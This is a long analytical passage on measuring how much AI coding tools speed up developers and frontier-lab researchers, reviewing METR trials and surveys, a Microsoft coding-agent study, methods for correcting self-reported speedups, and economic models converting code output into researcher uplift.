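TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the best cases in the data. This gave an overall cut in time of about 20%, a speed uplift of 1.25x. TFD meant this as a rough exercise, not a best guess. The estimate may still be too low, because the missing tasks may be unlike anything in the sample. The developer who avoided 20-hour tasks expected AI to cut their time by 90%, far more than the 12% in TFD's favorable group.

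### What 349 technical workers reported

People who refuse to work without AI may still be willing to answer questions about it. From February to April 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. It asked one question about speed and three about value:

- How long would it have taken to deliver work as valuable as last month's without AI?
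- How many copies of the respondent, without AI, would the team need to hire as a replacement?
- What fraction of the value would the respondent have produced without AI?

The median answer on speed was 3x, and the medians on the value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x. Two of the value questions should have produced nearly the same figure, because someone who would need two months to match last month's work without AI would produce about half its value in one month. METR found a meaningful gap between the answers to these two, so the wording alone can noticeably change a person's estimate.

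METR had expected an even larger gap between speed and value. It calculated that someone who spends a tenth of the week on a minor website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand gets a speed uplift of 3.9x from that alone.

Respondents' median estimate of their value uplift was 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and they expected 2.5x for March 2027. The 1.3x estimate is close to the speedup that developers in METR's first trial believed they were getting at about the same time, when AI was actually slowing them down. The survey covered different people in different jobs, so they may really have gained in 2025. But the match gives no reason to think that they judge their own gains better than the developers did.

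METR's own staff reported the lowest value uplift of any group. They may have given more accurate answers because they knew about the first trial, or that knowledge may have made them too skeptical. AI may also help less with their kind of work. METR weakly favors the first explanation, which would imply that the other groups overestimated their gains.

METR checked the claims of the seven people who had answered 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. In two cases, it could see public results of the work and was confident that the respondents had overstated their gains. In two others, the respondent's account did not fit METR's impression of what agents could do. One respondent seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. It had too little information about the remaining two. Seven outliers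 have almost no effect on a median, so this check does not show whether typical respondents also exaggerated.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer. METR recommends that frontier labs also put these questions to managers, who make decisions about what their teams' work is worth. METR also asked workers what they would give up to keep AI for a month. The median answer was 29% of their salary, but METR considers this weak evidence because employers get most of the benefit when an employee produces more.

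### Output at companies that adopted coding agents

In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) examined Microsoft's rollout of two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, between January and April 2026. Engineers chose for themselves whether to use the agents, so the study avoided the problem of people refusing to work without AI. The researchers counted merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase that the project has accepted.

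The study group was the engineers who used an agent in the first full week of January. For comparison, the researchers took engineers who never used either tool, divided them at random into ten groups and tracked each group's average output. They fitted a statistical model to how the adopters' output had moved with these averages over the previous 15 months, then used it to estimate how many pull requests the adopters would have merged from January onward without an agent. The adopters merged 24% more than the model predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

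This is a quasi-experiment, because the engineers chose whether to adopt the tools. If many adopters worked on a product that shipped that spring, their output would have risen anyway. As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues ran the same analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025. They found a change of −1.1%, with an interval that included zero, which suggests the adopters weren't already pulling ahead. The check can't rule out something that affected only the adopters after January.

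Engineers also merged 15% more changes in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in their own weeks without one, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. The researchers do not treat this as proof that the agents caused the increase. An engineer who spends most of a week in meetings will use the agent less and merge fewer changes, even if the agent makes no difference.

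Microsoft's engineers already had AI in their code editors, so the 24% measures the gain from coding agents on top of those older tools. Earlier research at the company found that access to the original GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, raised weekly pull requests by 12.9–21.8%, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). If the two gains multiply, engineers with both kinds of tool produce roughly 1.4 to 1.5 times as many pull requests as they would with no AI. The true figure is lower if agents have replaced the older tools for some work.

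Pull requests are as imperfect a measure of value as the labs' own counts of code, and some Microsoft engineers said they now made changes they would never have attempted before. Problems may also appear later. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, whose individual gains had persisted up to May 2026. However, their review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains.

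Murphy-Hill and colleagues work for a company that sells one of the two agents, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced their study. Results elsewhere vary widely. Their summary of other research includes some randomized field experiments that found no significant change in merged pull requests and at least one that found a significant increase. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) recounts an older trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, which found a 26% gain, concentrated among junior developers. Among open-source projects that adopted the code editor Cursor, output rose at first, but the gain had disappeared by the third month. *Agentic Much?* (2026) adds that the code in those projects became more complex and triggered more automated warnings. At Microsoft, the gain had not clearly faded after four months.

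### Comparing one model with another

Bowley doubted that anyone could still design a practical controlled experiment when everyone uses AI. METR's latest method avoids this problem by giving all participants AI and varying only the model. In METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on November 30, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned people to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose).

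Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. All participants used AI on an assigned task, which avoids the two main problems of the previous experiment. The task also resembles research at a frontier lab much more than fixing bugs in open-source software does. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people experienced in trials of this kind, lists standardized tasks among the emerging solutions to the problems such trials face.

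The 1.8x applies to one task with an easily measured goal, the kind of work agents do best. It may also depend on where the comparison stops. In optimization work, the largest improvements often come early, and people may spend the final hours on small refinements. If that happened here, a slightly better result with Fable 5 would count as a large time saving. Most importantly, the baseline is an earlier AI model, Opus 4.6, so the 1.8x leaves out any speedup Opus 4.6 already provided over working without AI.

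By contrast, developers merged work at almost the same rate after losing access to Fable 5, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article about a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard. A US export-control order cut off access to the model for about two and a half weeks from June 12, 2026, and developers who had used it in Claude Code went back to older models, mostly Opus 4.8. Five other model upgrades in 2026 brought no reliable increase in merged work either, whereas starting to use a coding agent at all made a much larger difference.

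Both results could be right. Opus 4.8 is newer than the Opus 4.6 in METR's pilot, so the difference between the models was probably smaller. Developers could have spent the interruption finishing work they had started with Fable 5. The number of changes they merge may also depend more on how quickly colleagues review them than on how quickly anyone writes them, and a better model might improve each change without increasing the number. Even so, Hua's finding is a reason not to assume that a speedup on a single task will raise a team's output by the same amount.

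### What controlled evidence says about current tools

The four comparisons cannot simply be averaged, because they measure different outcomes against different baselines.

| Study | AI tested | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's second experiment | Tools from late 2025 | No AI | 18% less time for returning developers, 4% less for new ones |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Coding agents, January–April 2026 | Mostly older AI tools in code editors | 24% more merged pull requests |
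| METR's fixed-task pilot | Fable 5 | Opus 4.6 | Same result in 4.4 hours instead of 8 |
| Hua, as reported by Pipeline Mag | Fable 5 | Mostly Opus 4.8 | Little change in merged work |

In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures of productivity across studies of AI coding assistants, though a typical study used only five. They concluded that the assistants can help, but that the evidence does not support a simple answer for every setting.

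The evidence best supports a gain of roughly 1.2x to 1.5x for ordinary programming with the tools of early 2026. The lower end comes from Microsoft's measured increase and the upper end from the rough total that includes older tools. METR's second experiment found a smaller gain, but it tested earlier tools and probably underestimated their effect. AI is now unlikely to slow most experienced developers down, although the evidence for this is weaker than a clean repeat of the first trial would have been.

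None of these studies shows a severalfold gain over working without AI, but they don't rule one out for some people. METR's second experiment lost the developers and tasks with the largest expected gains, Microsoft's 24% is an average across heavy and light users, and neither study tested a model as capable as Fable 5. No trial has therefore properly tested a lab researcher's claim to work four times as fast.

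## Deciding how far the trials apply inside a frontier lab

METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, and that they believed it had sped them up. Both findings can count against a lab's self-reports, but a forecaster has to consider them separately, because the slowdown may not carry over to a frontier lab even if the misjudgment does.

### Whether the slowdown carries over

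A frontier lab in 2026 differs from the trial in almost everything that affects speed, and most of the differences favor the lab.

| Feature | The 2025 trial | A frontier lab in 2026 | Effect on the lab's speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | The newest models, some of them unreleased | Raises it |
| Practice | More than half had never used Cursor | Daily work with coding agents | Probably raises it |
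| Computing budget | Small | Up to thousands of dollars' worth of use a day | Raises it by an unknown amount |
| Parallel agents | Mostly one task at a time | Often several agents at once | Raises speed more than value |
| Code | Mature public projects with strict review | Throwaway scripts as well as large shared systems | Raises it, mainly for the scripts |
| Delegation | Free to skip AI on any task | Also free to plan the work around agents | Probably raises it |
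| Work other than coding | Mostly left out | A large part of the job | Lowers it for the job as a whole |

Newer models are probably the strongest reason the trial's results may not apply inside a frontier lab. In METR's fixed-task pilot, switching from one 2026 model to another made people 1.8 times as fast, and the models in the trial were about a year older than the earlier of those two. Practice with AI tools is a weaker reason, because the trial's data on experienced users were inconclusive.

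Budgets for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, also differ enormously between the trial and a frontier lab. Normal use of Cursor rarely produced more than a few thousand tokens. Becker and colleagues point out that developers could have had agents attempt the same problem many times and used another model to pick the best attempt, but the trial did not test this. However, earlier experiments had found speedups with similarly small budgets, so a shortage of tokens can't explain this trial's slowdown.

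Some evidence on parallel agents comes from METR (2026), which analyzed 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven of its own staff ran in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each session, and METR compared this with the time the staff had spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x across the seven. The person with the highest figure kept at least 2.3 agents running on average, while the other six averaged between 1 and 1.5. METR concluded that trials in which people do one task at a time may understate how much AI can help them.

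But METR regards these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain, partly because people use agents for work they would otherwise skip. In a sample of eight code changes by one employee, such work made up about 47% of the time the changes were estimated to take without AI. People who run more agents may also take on more of this work.

The difference in code helps the lab most with small experiments. A researcher may need a script for only a day, so it doesn't have to meet the standards of a ten-year-old public project. One employee told Anthropic that they give "throwaway debug[ging] or research code" straight to Claude. The company's pretraining team used Claude Code mostly to build new features, and much of that work was running extra experiments. But labs also maintain large systems for training models, where a bug can ruin an expensive run. Work on those systems looks more like the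 work in the trial. Throwaway code is risky too, because an error in an unreviewed experiment can produce a false result.

Work other than coding, however, lowers the overall speedup. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with Claude at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings. The day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the overall speedup is 2.5x. AI can help with some of the other work too, but the trial provides almost no evidence about that.

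### Anthropic's argument about delegation

Anthropic argues that its staff avoid the kinds of task that slowed METR's developers. In its 2025 interviews, staff said they favored work that was self-contained, or simple but outside their expertise. One person usually wouldn't use Claude for a job of less than ten minutes. Another described a "cold start problem", in which engineers know things about their team's code that Claude doesn't, and explaining them can take longer than doing the job. METR also lists developers' familiarity with the code and their unwritten knowledge of it among the likely explanations for the slowdown. Anthropic suggests that its staff may have learned to delegate strategically, which it says the METR study did not account for.

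The trial gives this argument some support. AI did not slow developers down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time, so people seem able to recognize work that suits it. Someone who gave AI only that work could avoid most of the slowdown.

However, METR's developers could also choose to work by hand when AI was allowed. Becker and colleagues examined recordings from such tasks and found the developers doing so in only about 16% of them. To avoid the same losses, Anthropic's staff would need better judgment about when to use AI, and the evidence that they have it comes mainly from what they told the company's interviewers.

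The interviews and usage data don't fit the argument perfectly either. One employee said they "basically always" let Claude take the first try at a coding problem, and another had begun using it for all their coding. Staff said they generally kept design for themselves, but in the 200,000 Claude Code sessions Anthropic classified from February and August 2025, the share that involved designing or planning code rose from 1% to 10%. The sessions don't show which tasks people chose to do by hand, so they can't confirm that anyone followed the rules described in the interviews.

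Selective delegation also explains less about 2026. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, so staff could keep little of the difficult or familiar code for themselves. If they still avoid the slowdown, it is probably mainly because newer models can handle work that people used to keep.

Together, these differences make the 19% increase in time a poor prediction for a frontier lab. AI very probably speeds up coding there, but the trial can't show by how much.

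### Whether the overestimate carries over

The developers in METR's trial did almost half of their tasks without AI and still misjudged its effect. Lab staff who have not written code by hand for months have even less to compare their work with.

Easier work may also feel faster at a lab, as it may have in the trial. Anthropic staff estimated that 44% of their work with Claude consisted of tasks they would not have enjoyed doing themselves. Avoiding an hour of dull work may feel like saving more than an hour, and time spent waiting for an agent may not feel like work.

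Knowing a lot about AI doesn't seem to prevent the mistake. Machine learning experts, some of them from frontier labs, misjudged the trial's result by more than the developers did. But they were judging other people's work, and might judge their own more accurately.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, attributes part of the misjudgment in the trial to inexperience with AI, which he says does not apply to Anthropic's staff (Kwa 2026). The trial offers only limited support for this explanation, since weeks of practice barely changed the developers' estimates. Kwa also thinks that writing code has become more fun, so people may spend more time on it than their research justifies, and he expects this problem to grow as the speedup does. If he is right, staff could still overestimate their gains by counting a great deal of code that adds little to their research.

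A better reason to expect smaller errors is that some gains are too large to mistake. Somebody who thinks AI cut a job from 100 minutes to 80 could easily be wrong about whether it helped at all, but somebody who finishes a familiar week-long job in an afternoon could not. However, a figure like 4x covers all of a person's work, including tasks where AI barely helped and tasks that nobody would have done by hand, so it can be far too high even if every memorable success is real.

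Two comparisons suggest that self-reports are not always the highest estimate. Anthropic found that each engineer merged 67% more pull requests per day after its engineering organization adopted Claude Code, while staff in the August 2025 survey reported a 50% gain. The figures cover different groups, and pull requests are an imperfect measure, but the comparison gives no sign that staff grossly exaggerated. METR also asked several of its staff how much faster Claude Code had made that day's tasks, and all of them gave lower figures than the AI model had estimated for them. This is weaker evidence against exaggeration than it appears, because the model probably overestimated the savings and METR's staff have unusual reason to be cautious.

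The 2025 trial is the only study METR knows of that checked people's estimates of their gains against a field experiment on the same people. In other studies, surveys have tended to find larger gains than experiments, but most of the surveys are newer, so better tools could account for some of the gap. Nobody has yet measured how accurate such estimates are in a group that AI speeds up several times over. The most reasonable assumption is that lab staff still overestimate their gains, by an unknown amount.

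### Correcting a reported speedup

The simplest correction is to assume that people always overestimate their speed by the same factor as METR's developers did. The developers believed that a task that takes 100 minutes without AI took 80 minutes with it, when it actually took 119, so the factor is 119 / 80, or about 1.5. Dividing the 4x from Anthropic's March 2026 poll by this factor gives about 2.7x.

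Even this calculation is less precise than it looks. The trial's confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the correction factor ranges from about 1.3 to 1.7, and the corrected figure from 3.1x down to 2.3x. That range doesn't include the uncertainty in the developers' own estimate.

Another correction subtracts the developers' error in percentage points. They believed AI had cut the time their work took by 20%, but it had increased that time by 19%, so they were wrong by 39 points. A 4x speedup is a 75% cut in time. Subtracting 39 points leaves a 36% cut, or a speedup of about 1.6x.

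Both methods reproduce the trial's result, because both start from it, but they diverge quickly for larger gains.

| Reported speedup | Divided by the trial's factor | After subtracting 39 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | 0.84x | 0.84x |
| 1.5x | 1.0x | 0.95x |
| 2x | 1.3x | 1.1x |
| 4x | 2.7x | 1.6x |
| 12x | 8.1x | 2.1x |

Which method is better depends on how people misjudge their speed. METR's developers in effect overlooked 39 of the 119 minutes they spent, or about a third. If people always overlook a third of the time they spend working with AI, dividing is correct, and someone who believes AI cut a 100-minute job to 25 minutes really spent about 37. If they instead overlook 39 minutes for every 100 the work would take by hand, subtracting is correct, and the job took 64.

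Neither pattern is established for large gains. Subtracting can never give a result above about 2.6x, however much AI helps. Dividing turns every reported gain below about 1.5x into a slowdown, so somebody who correctly noticed a 20% gain would appear to have lost time. The real error might nearly disappear when gains are obvious, or it might grow because people forget how long the work used to take and fill the time they save with less valuable tasks.

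The lower result for a reported 4x is close to the 1.55x researcher uplift Greenblatt guessed in the Redwood Research essay. The similarity doesn't support the subtraction method, because he didn't derive his guess from the trial.

For a reported 4x, 2.7x is a reasonable placeholder for the corrected figure, but anything from about 1.6x to 4x is plausible. The March poll asked staff about output, so the corrected figure is also a rough estimate of output, and it may still be higher than researcher uplift.

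### Trials that could work inside a lab

A lab could avoid some of the problems that spoiled METR's second experiment. METR depended on volunteers who disliked working without AI, while a lab can make a trial part of the job. The lab would still lose some work. Suppose 20 researchers give up AI for a month. If AI makes them four times as productive, the lab loses three quarters of their usual output, or 15 researcher-months. If the true gain is 1.5x, it loses fewer than seven. A lab that believes its own high estimates will therefore expect to lose more work by running the trial.

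METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people follow the rules. A lab could randomly choose which researchers give up AI for a week or two. They would first need time to practice working without it, or the trial would partly measure how rusty they had become.

**Assigning people instead of tasks.** In another of METR's designs, each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. Participants then have less opportunity to withhold particular tasks, and the lab can compare everything each person finishes over the whole period, including work that several agents do at once. But the design needs more participants, and METR expects it to increase refusals. Researchers' output also varies so much that a trial with a few dozen people could miss a moderate gain.

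**Fixed research tasks.** Chan and colleagues propose comparing how people alone, AI alone, and people with AI perform on the same AI research tasks, with set rules for how people and AI work together. They rate this as moderately feasible, since recruiting experts is expensive but many existing benchmarks could supply the tasks. A lab could also use problems from its own finished projects, as long as neither the participants nor the models had seen the solutions. The result would depend heavily on which tasks the lab chose, because clearly defined problems favor agents working alone, while long, vague projects favor people working with agents.

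A lab could randomize which teams get a new internal model first. Nobody would have to work without AI, so this would probably be the easiest trial to run. It would measure only the gain over the previous model, and it might understate that gain, because teams with the old model would also benefit from code and results shared by teams with the new one.

Session records could reduce the burden of any of these trials. METR proposes checking its method for estimating time savings against a randomized trial, and encourages AI developers to run similar analyses on their own records. If the estimates matched the trial's results, a lab could use them to track the speedup monthly without repeatedly taking AI away. This would be premature now, because METR has compared the AI model's estimates with only 34 human ones, and the two sets typically differed by a factor of two to three.

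Researchers should also ask participants in every trial how much they think AI helped, before they learn the result. This would take almost no effort, and in a trial that included work without AI, the answers would show how far people misjudge large gains. Dividing would look like the better correction if participants who reported 4x were actually 2.7 times as fast, and subtracting would look better if they were 1.6 times as fast.

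A lab could keep its research tasks secret and still let an outside organization publish the speedup, the participants' own estimates and the number of people who dropped out. METR assessed Anthropic under similar terms in the autumn of 2026. The company could redact any non-public information, but METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

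## Converting faster coding into researcher output

The effect of faster coding on a researcher's output depends on how much of the job is coding and on what the researcher does with the time saved.

### Amdahl's law and what it leaves out

The simplest conversion is Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl presented in 1967. He was describing computers, but the rule fits any job in which one part speeds up and the rest does not. If coding takes a share b of a researcher's time and AI makes coding g times as fast, the researcher finishes the old workload faster by a factor of

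1 / ((1 − b) + b/g)

If coding is half of a researcher's job and becomes eight times as fast, the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the researcher's speed, because the other half of the job would take as long as before. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code, which the company calls a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

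But Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, so it leaves out the extra experiments they run once coding is faster. METR (2026) therefore separates uplift on old tasks, which is what Amdahl's law gives, from uplift on new tasks, which is how many times longer people's present work would take without AI. Value uplift should lie between the two. It should be higher than uplift on old tasks, which leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI has sped up, and lower than uplift on new tasks, which counts that work at the full time it would take without AI, more than people were mostly willing to spend on it.

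METR gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day on documents and four on pull requests. The value of the engineer's output is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. The table shows the result if pull requests become two or five times as fast, and the same calculation for a researcher whose coding becomes eight times as fast.

| What speeds up (half of working time) | Uplift on old tasks | Value uplift | Uplift on new tasks |
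|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, 2x | 1.3x | 1.4x | 1.5x |
| Pull requests, 5x | 1.7x | 2.2x | 3x |
| Coding, 8x | 1.8x | 2.8x | 4.5x |

The gap widens as the speedup grows. An employee who estimates how long last week's work would have taken without AI is estimating the last column, so an accurate answer of 4.5x could correspond to a value uplift of 2.8x.

The ordering holds only if people know how much AI speeds up each task and divide their time to get the most value. METR's own 2025 trial is a reason to doubt the first condition.

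### Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code output

In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa tried to estimate researcher uplift at Anthropic from the company's report that contributors were merging eight times as much code as before. The assumptions and conclusion are his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree with them. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

He starts with a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard economic formula for output that needs more than one input:

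Y = C^b × N^(1−b)

Y is the value of the research, C the amount of code, N the amount of everything else the researcher does, and b the share of time that went into coding before AI. In this model, each doubling of code raises output by the same percentage. If AI speeds up nothing but coding, N stays the same, and researcher uplift U depends only on b and on M, the factor by which code output has grown:

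U = M^b

With M = 8 and b = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

The uplift depends heavily on b. Kwa uses 0.5 because it is roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he acknowledges that a fuller analysis would vary it. The same eightfold rise gives an uplift of 2x if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, and 4x if they spent two thirds.

**The general model.** Cobb-Douglas also fixes how well extra code makes up for a shortage of other work. Kwa relaxes this with a CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

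Y = [b × C^r + (1−b) × N^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ−1)/σ

The new symbol, σ, is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is close to zero, more code is useless unless researchers also do more of everything else, just as extra left shoes are useless without right ones. When σ is large, code can largely replace other work. Setting σ to 1 gives Cobb-Douglas. If g is the coding uplift, and researchers divide their time in the best way both before and after AI, then

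U = [b × g^(σ−1) + (1−b)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

At σ = 0, code cannot replace other work at all, and the formula for U becomes Amdahl's law. Amdahl's law is therefore the model's most pessimistic case.

Between that case and Cobb-Douglas, the speedup from faster coding is still limited, but the limit is higher. If coding is half the job, infinitely fast coding gives at most a 2x speedup when σ is 0 and 4x when σ is 0.5. When σ is 1 or more, there is no limit. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) uses the same kind of function for research in general. In an example equivalent to σ = 0.5, machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a third of research spending, and progress speeds up 2.25 times. Amdahl's law would allow only 1.5x. If AI can improve only half of those tasks, Jones's figure falls to 1.44x.

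Nobody outside Anthropic knows g or σ, but M is public. Kwa's calculation takes M = 8 and b = 0.5 and finds the coding uplift that each value of σ would require:

| σ | Coding uplift needed (g) | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | About 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
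| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The coding uplift varies enormously with how well code substitutes for other work, but researcher uplift barely changes because the size of the coding uplift and the ease of substitution have nearly offsetting effects. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would produce eight times as much of it only if coding had become extremely fast, so they spend little time on it and have more time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, researchers move most of their time into coding, so a modest coding uplift is enough to explain the eightfold rise.

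How exactly they cancel depends on M. Near σ = 1, the change in the logarithm of U is approximately

b(1−b) × [−ln M + (ln M)²/2] × (σ−1)

The expression in square brackets is zero when M = e², or about 7.39. At M = 8 it is only 0.08, so U stays within 3% of 2.83 for any σ from 0.5 to 2. U barely depends on σ here only because the number Anthropic reported happens to be close to e², and this will not last if code output keeps growing. At M = 30, the same range of σ would give a researcher uplift of about 3.5x to 8.5x.

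Kwa concludes that labs should track code output rather than coding uplift. A forecaster who knows only that coding is eight times as fast can't pin down U, which could be 1.8x at σ = 0 or 4.5x at σ = 2. Code output is more informative because it also reflects how much time people think is worth spending on coding.

The top rows of the table also give a lower bound on σ. With σ = 0, code output could never more than double, so an eightfold rise would be impossible. At σ = 0.3, Anthropic's researchers would be coding 114 times as fast and spending 3.5% of their time on it, which Kwa considers implausible. He takes 0.5 as the lowest reasonable value. But this argument holds only if every line is worth writing. If people produce code that adds nothing to their research, code output can grow eightfold at any σ, so the rise doesn't rule out a severe bottleneck.

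### When AI helps less with the important code

So far the model treats all code alike, but AI probably speeds up writing a plotting script far more than changing a lab's main training system. Kwa's next version therefore splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts. He assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so a 27x speedup on low-stakes code would go with a 3x speedup on high-stakes code. He also assumes that the two kinds of code are poor substitutes for each other.

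| Low-stakes share of coding time before AI | Speedup on low-stakes code | Speedup on high-stakes code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4x | 2.1x | 2.33x |
| 70% | 13.8x | 2.4x | 2.39x |
| 50% | 22.6x | 2.8x | 2.49x |
| 30% | 44.9x | 3.6x | 2.66x |

In the 50% row, low-stakes code grows from half of all lines to about three quarters. The total number of lines is still eight times as large, but the value of the code is only about 6.2 times as large, and the square root of 6.2 is 2.49.

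Kwa rejects low-stakes shares below 30% or above 90%. A lower share would require a speedup of more than 45x on low-stakes code, and a higher one would mean that researchers at a frontier lab used to spend almost all their coding time on things that hardly mattered. But the cube root is his guess, and this version depends more on σ than the simpler one did. At a low-stakes share of 30%, changing the elasticity between the two kinds of code changes the result by up to 17%.

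### Longer code for the same job

All these figures assume that a line of code today is worth as much as a similar line was before AI. Willison recalls that 200 lines of working, debugged code used to be an incredibly good day's work for an engineer. He argues that a thousand lines a day would be an improvement only if they were as well tested and as easy to maintain.

To estimate how many extra lines AI uses for the same function, Kwa looked at the ten developers in METR's 2025 trial who finished tasks both with and without AI. Their completed changes added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code when AI was allowed. His central estimate is 1.83x, which he calls sketchy. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 leaves 4.4x, and the version with low-stakes and high-stakes code then gives a researcher uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x.

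The correction could be too large or too small. The developers used models from early 2025, and current models may behave differently. Some of the extra code may also have been useful, such as tests for cases that a person would have skipped.

Kwa doubts that verbosity inflates Anthropic's figure by much more than a factor of two, because code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and people who have used the newer models don't find them much wordier. Even if the whole rise to 2.5x had been padding, code output would have grown 3.2 times since then, enough for an uplift of about 1.8x in the Cobb-Douglas model. But Kwa also explains how padding could have grown. Researchers who produce code much faster may stop reading it, and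 so leave the unnecessary parts in.

One reader of the note guessed that AI uses 25–66% more lines than people do for the same function, and 50–100% more once instruction files for agents and unneeded tests are included. The reader added that people may trim AI's code before it goes into a product, but are much less likely to do so in research. Kwa agreed, but gave a wider range of 1.25x to 2.5x. To narrow it, he proposed giving an AI model large samples of AI-written and human-written code, having it delete as many lines as possible without changing what the code does, and comparing how much each sample shrinks. A lab could do this with little effort using its own code.

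### Code that is barely worth having

Deleting useless lines would still leave working programs that nobody much needs. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for low-value work that people do only because AI has made it easy. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR build a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, make a web interface for watching long agent runs, and redo a project's entire statistical method for one check.

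Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove in *Formal Uplift* that when people take on tasks only because AI has made them quick, the time saved can overstate the value gained by an arbitrarily large factor. One of them began building personal apps with Claude Code once a model could produce a working app at the first attempt. Each app would have taken months before and now took minutes, which felt like a huge gain in productivity. But he hadn't built the apps when earlier tools had already made the work much faster, which suggests that they were never worth much to him.

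Kwa's model allows for some of this, because at a low σ each additional piece of code is worth much less than the one before. He also suggests a minimum value for the additional code. If a researcher chooses to spend an hour on a minor tool that would have taken 25 hours by hand, the tool must be worth at least as much as an hour of important coding. Each of the 25 hours it replaces is then worth at least 4% of an hour of important coding. This minimum is very low, and it doesn't apply if the researcher built the tool for fun.

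Similar doubts apply to estimates for the wider economy. By one estimate, the Claude chatbot could raise productivity by about 17%, because people use it for 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and finish those tasks five times as fast. METR objects that a task such as "writing memos" covers many different memos. People may use Claude for the ones it handles best, or to write memos they would not have written before, so the fivefold speedup may not apply to the memos they used to write.

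Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimates that AI wrote more like 50% of the code merged across Anthropic at the time. The share would be closer to 90% if it included all code that was at all useful, even scripts run only once. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of the code, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of code with very little value.

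The distinction between merged and throwaway code also affects Kwa's calculation. Anthropic's eightfold figure covers only merged code, so it leaves out many of the quick scripts that researchers write for a single experiment. Total code could have grown more than eightfold, though much of the difference would be the least valuable code.

### Why people might write too much code

The model assumes that researchers divide their time to maximize research progress. Kwa accepts that this is dubious, since convenience, company policy and the fun of coding with an agent also influence what people work on. He expects this distortion to grow with the speedup, whereas verbosity should inflate the code count by a roughly constant factor.

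Another reader pointed out that the reasoning works equally well in reverse. Kwa trusts that researchers wouldn't waste their time, and infers that the extra code must be valuable. Someone confident that code can't easily replace other research work would infer from the same eightfold rise that people are wasting their time. We can't tell which of them is right from the code count alone.

The same reader thought that most of the new code was for products such as Claude Code. This code helps Anthropic win customers but does little for AI research. Kwa accepts that if the gains were concentrated in jobs other than research, Anthropic's research would have sped up by less than he estimated. The reader also suspected that some employees write more code, even without a reward for it, because it is a visible sign of productivity that the company and the press like to report.

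A software engineer who works with agents every day described a different problem. The engineer's team now produces far more code, but much of it is for marginal changes that nobody would have made before. The team's main bottleneck is product ideas. It can test them faster and more cheaply, but it finds good ones about as often as before. If research works the same way, σ is low, and a lab that runs many more experiments may make few additional discoveries.

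### What happened on GitHub

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) gives some idea of how much extra code turns into finished work. The study followed more than 100,000 ordinary developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. After 21 to 30 weeks, developers using coding agents that work alongside them in real time changed 8.4 times as many lines per week, close to Anthropic's figure. But they opened only 1.65 times as many pull requests and published 1.2 times as many software releases.

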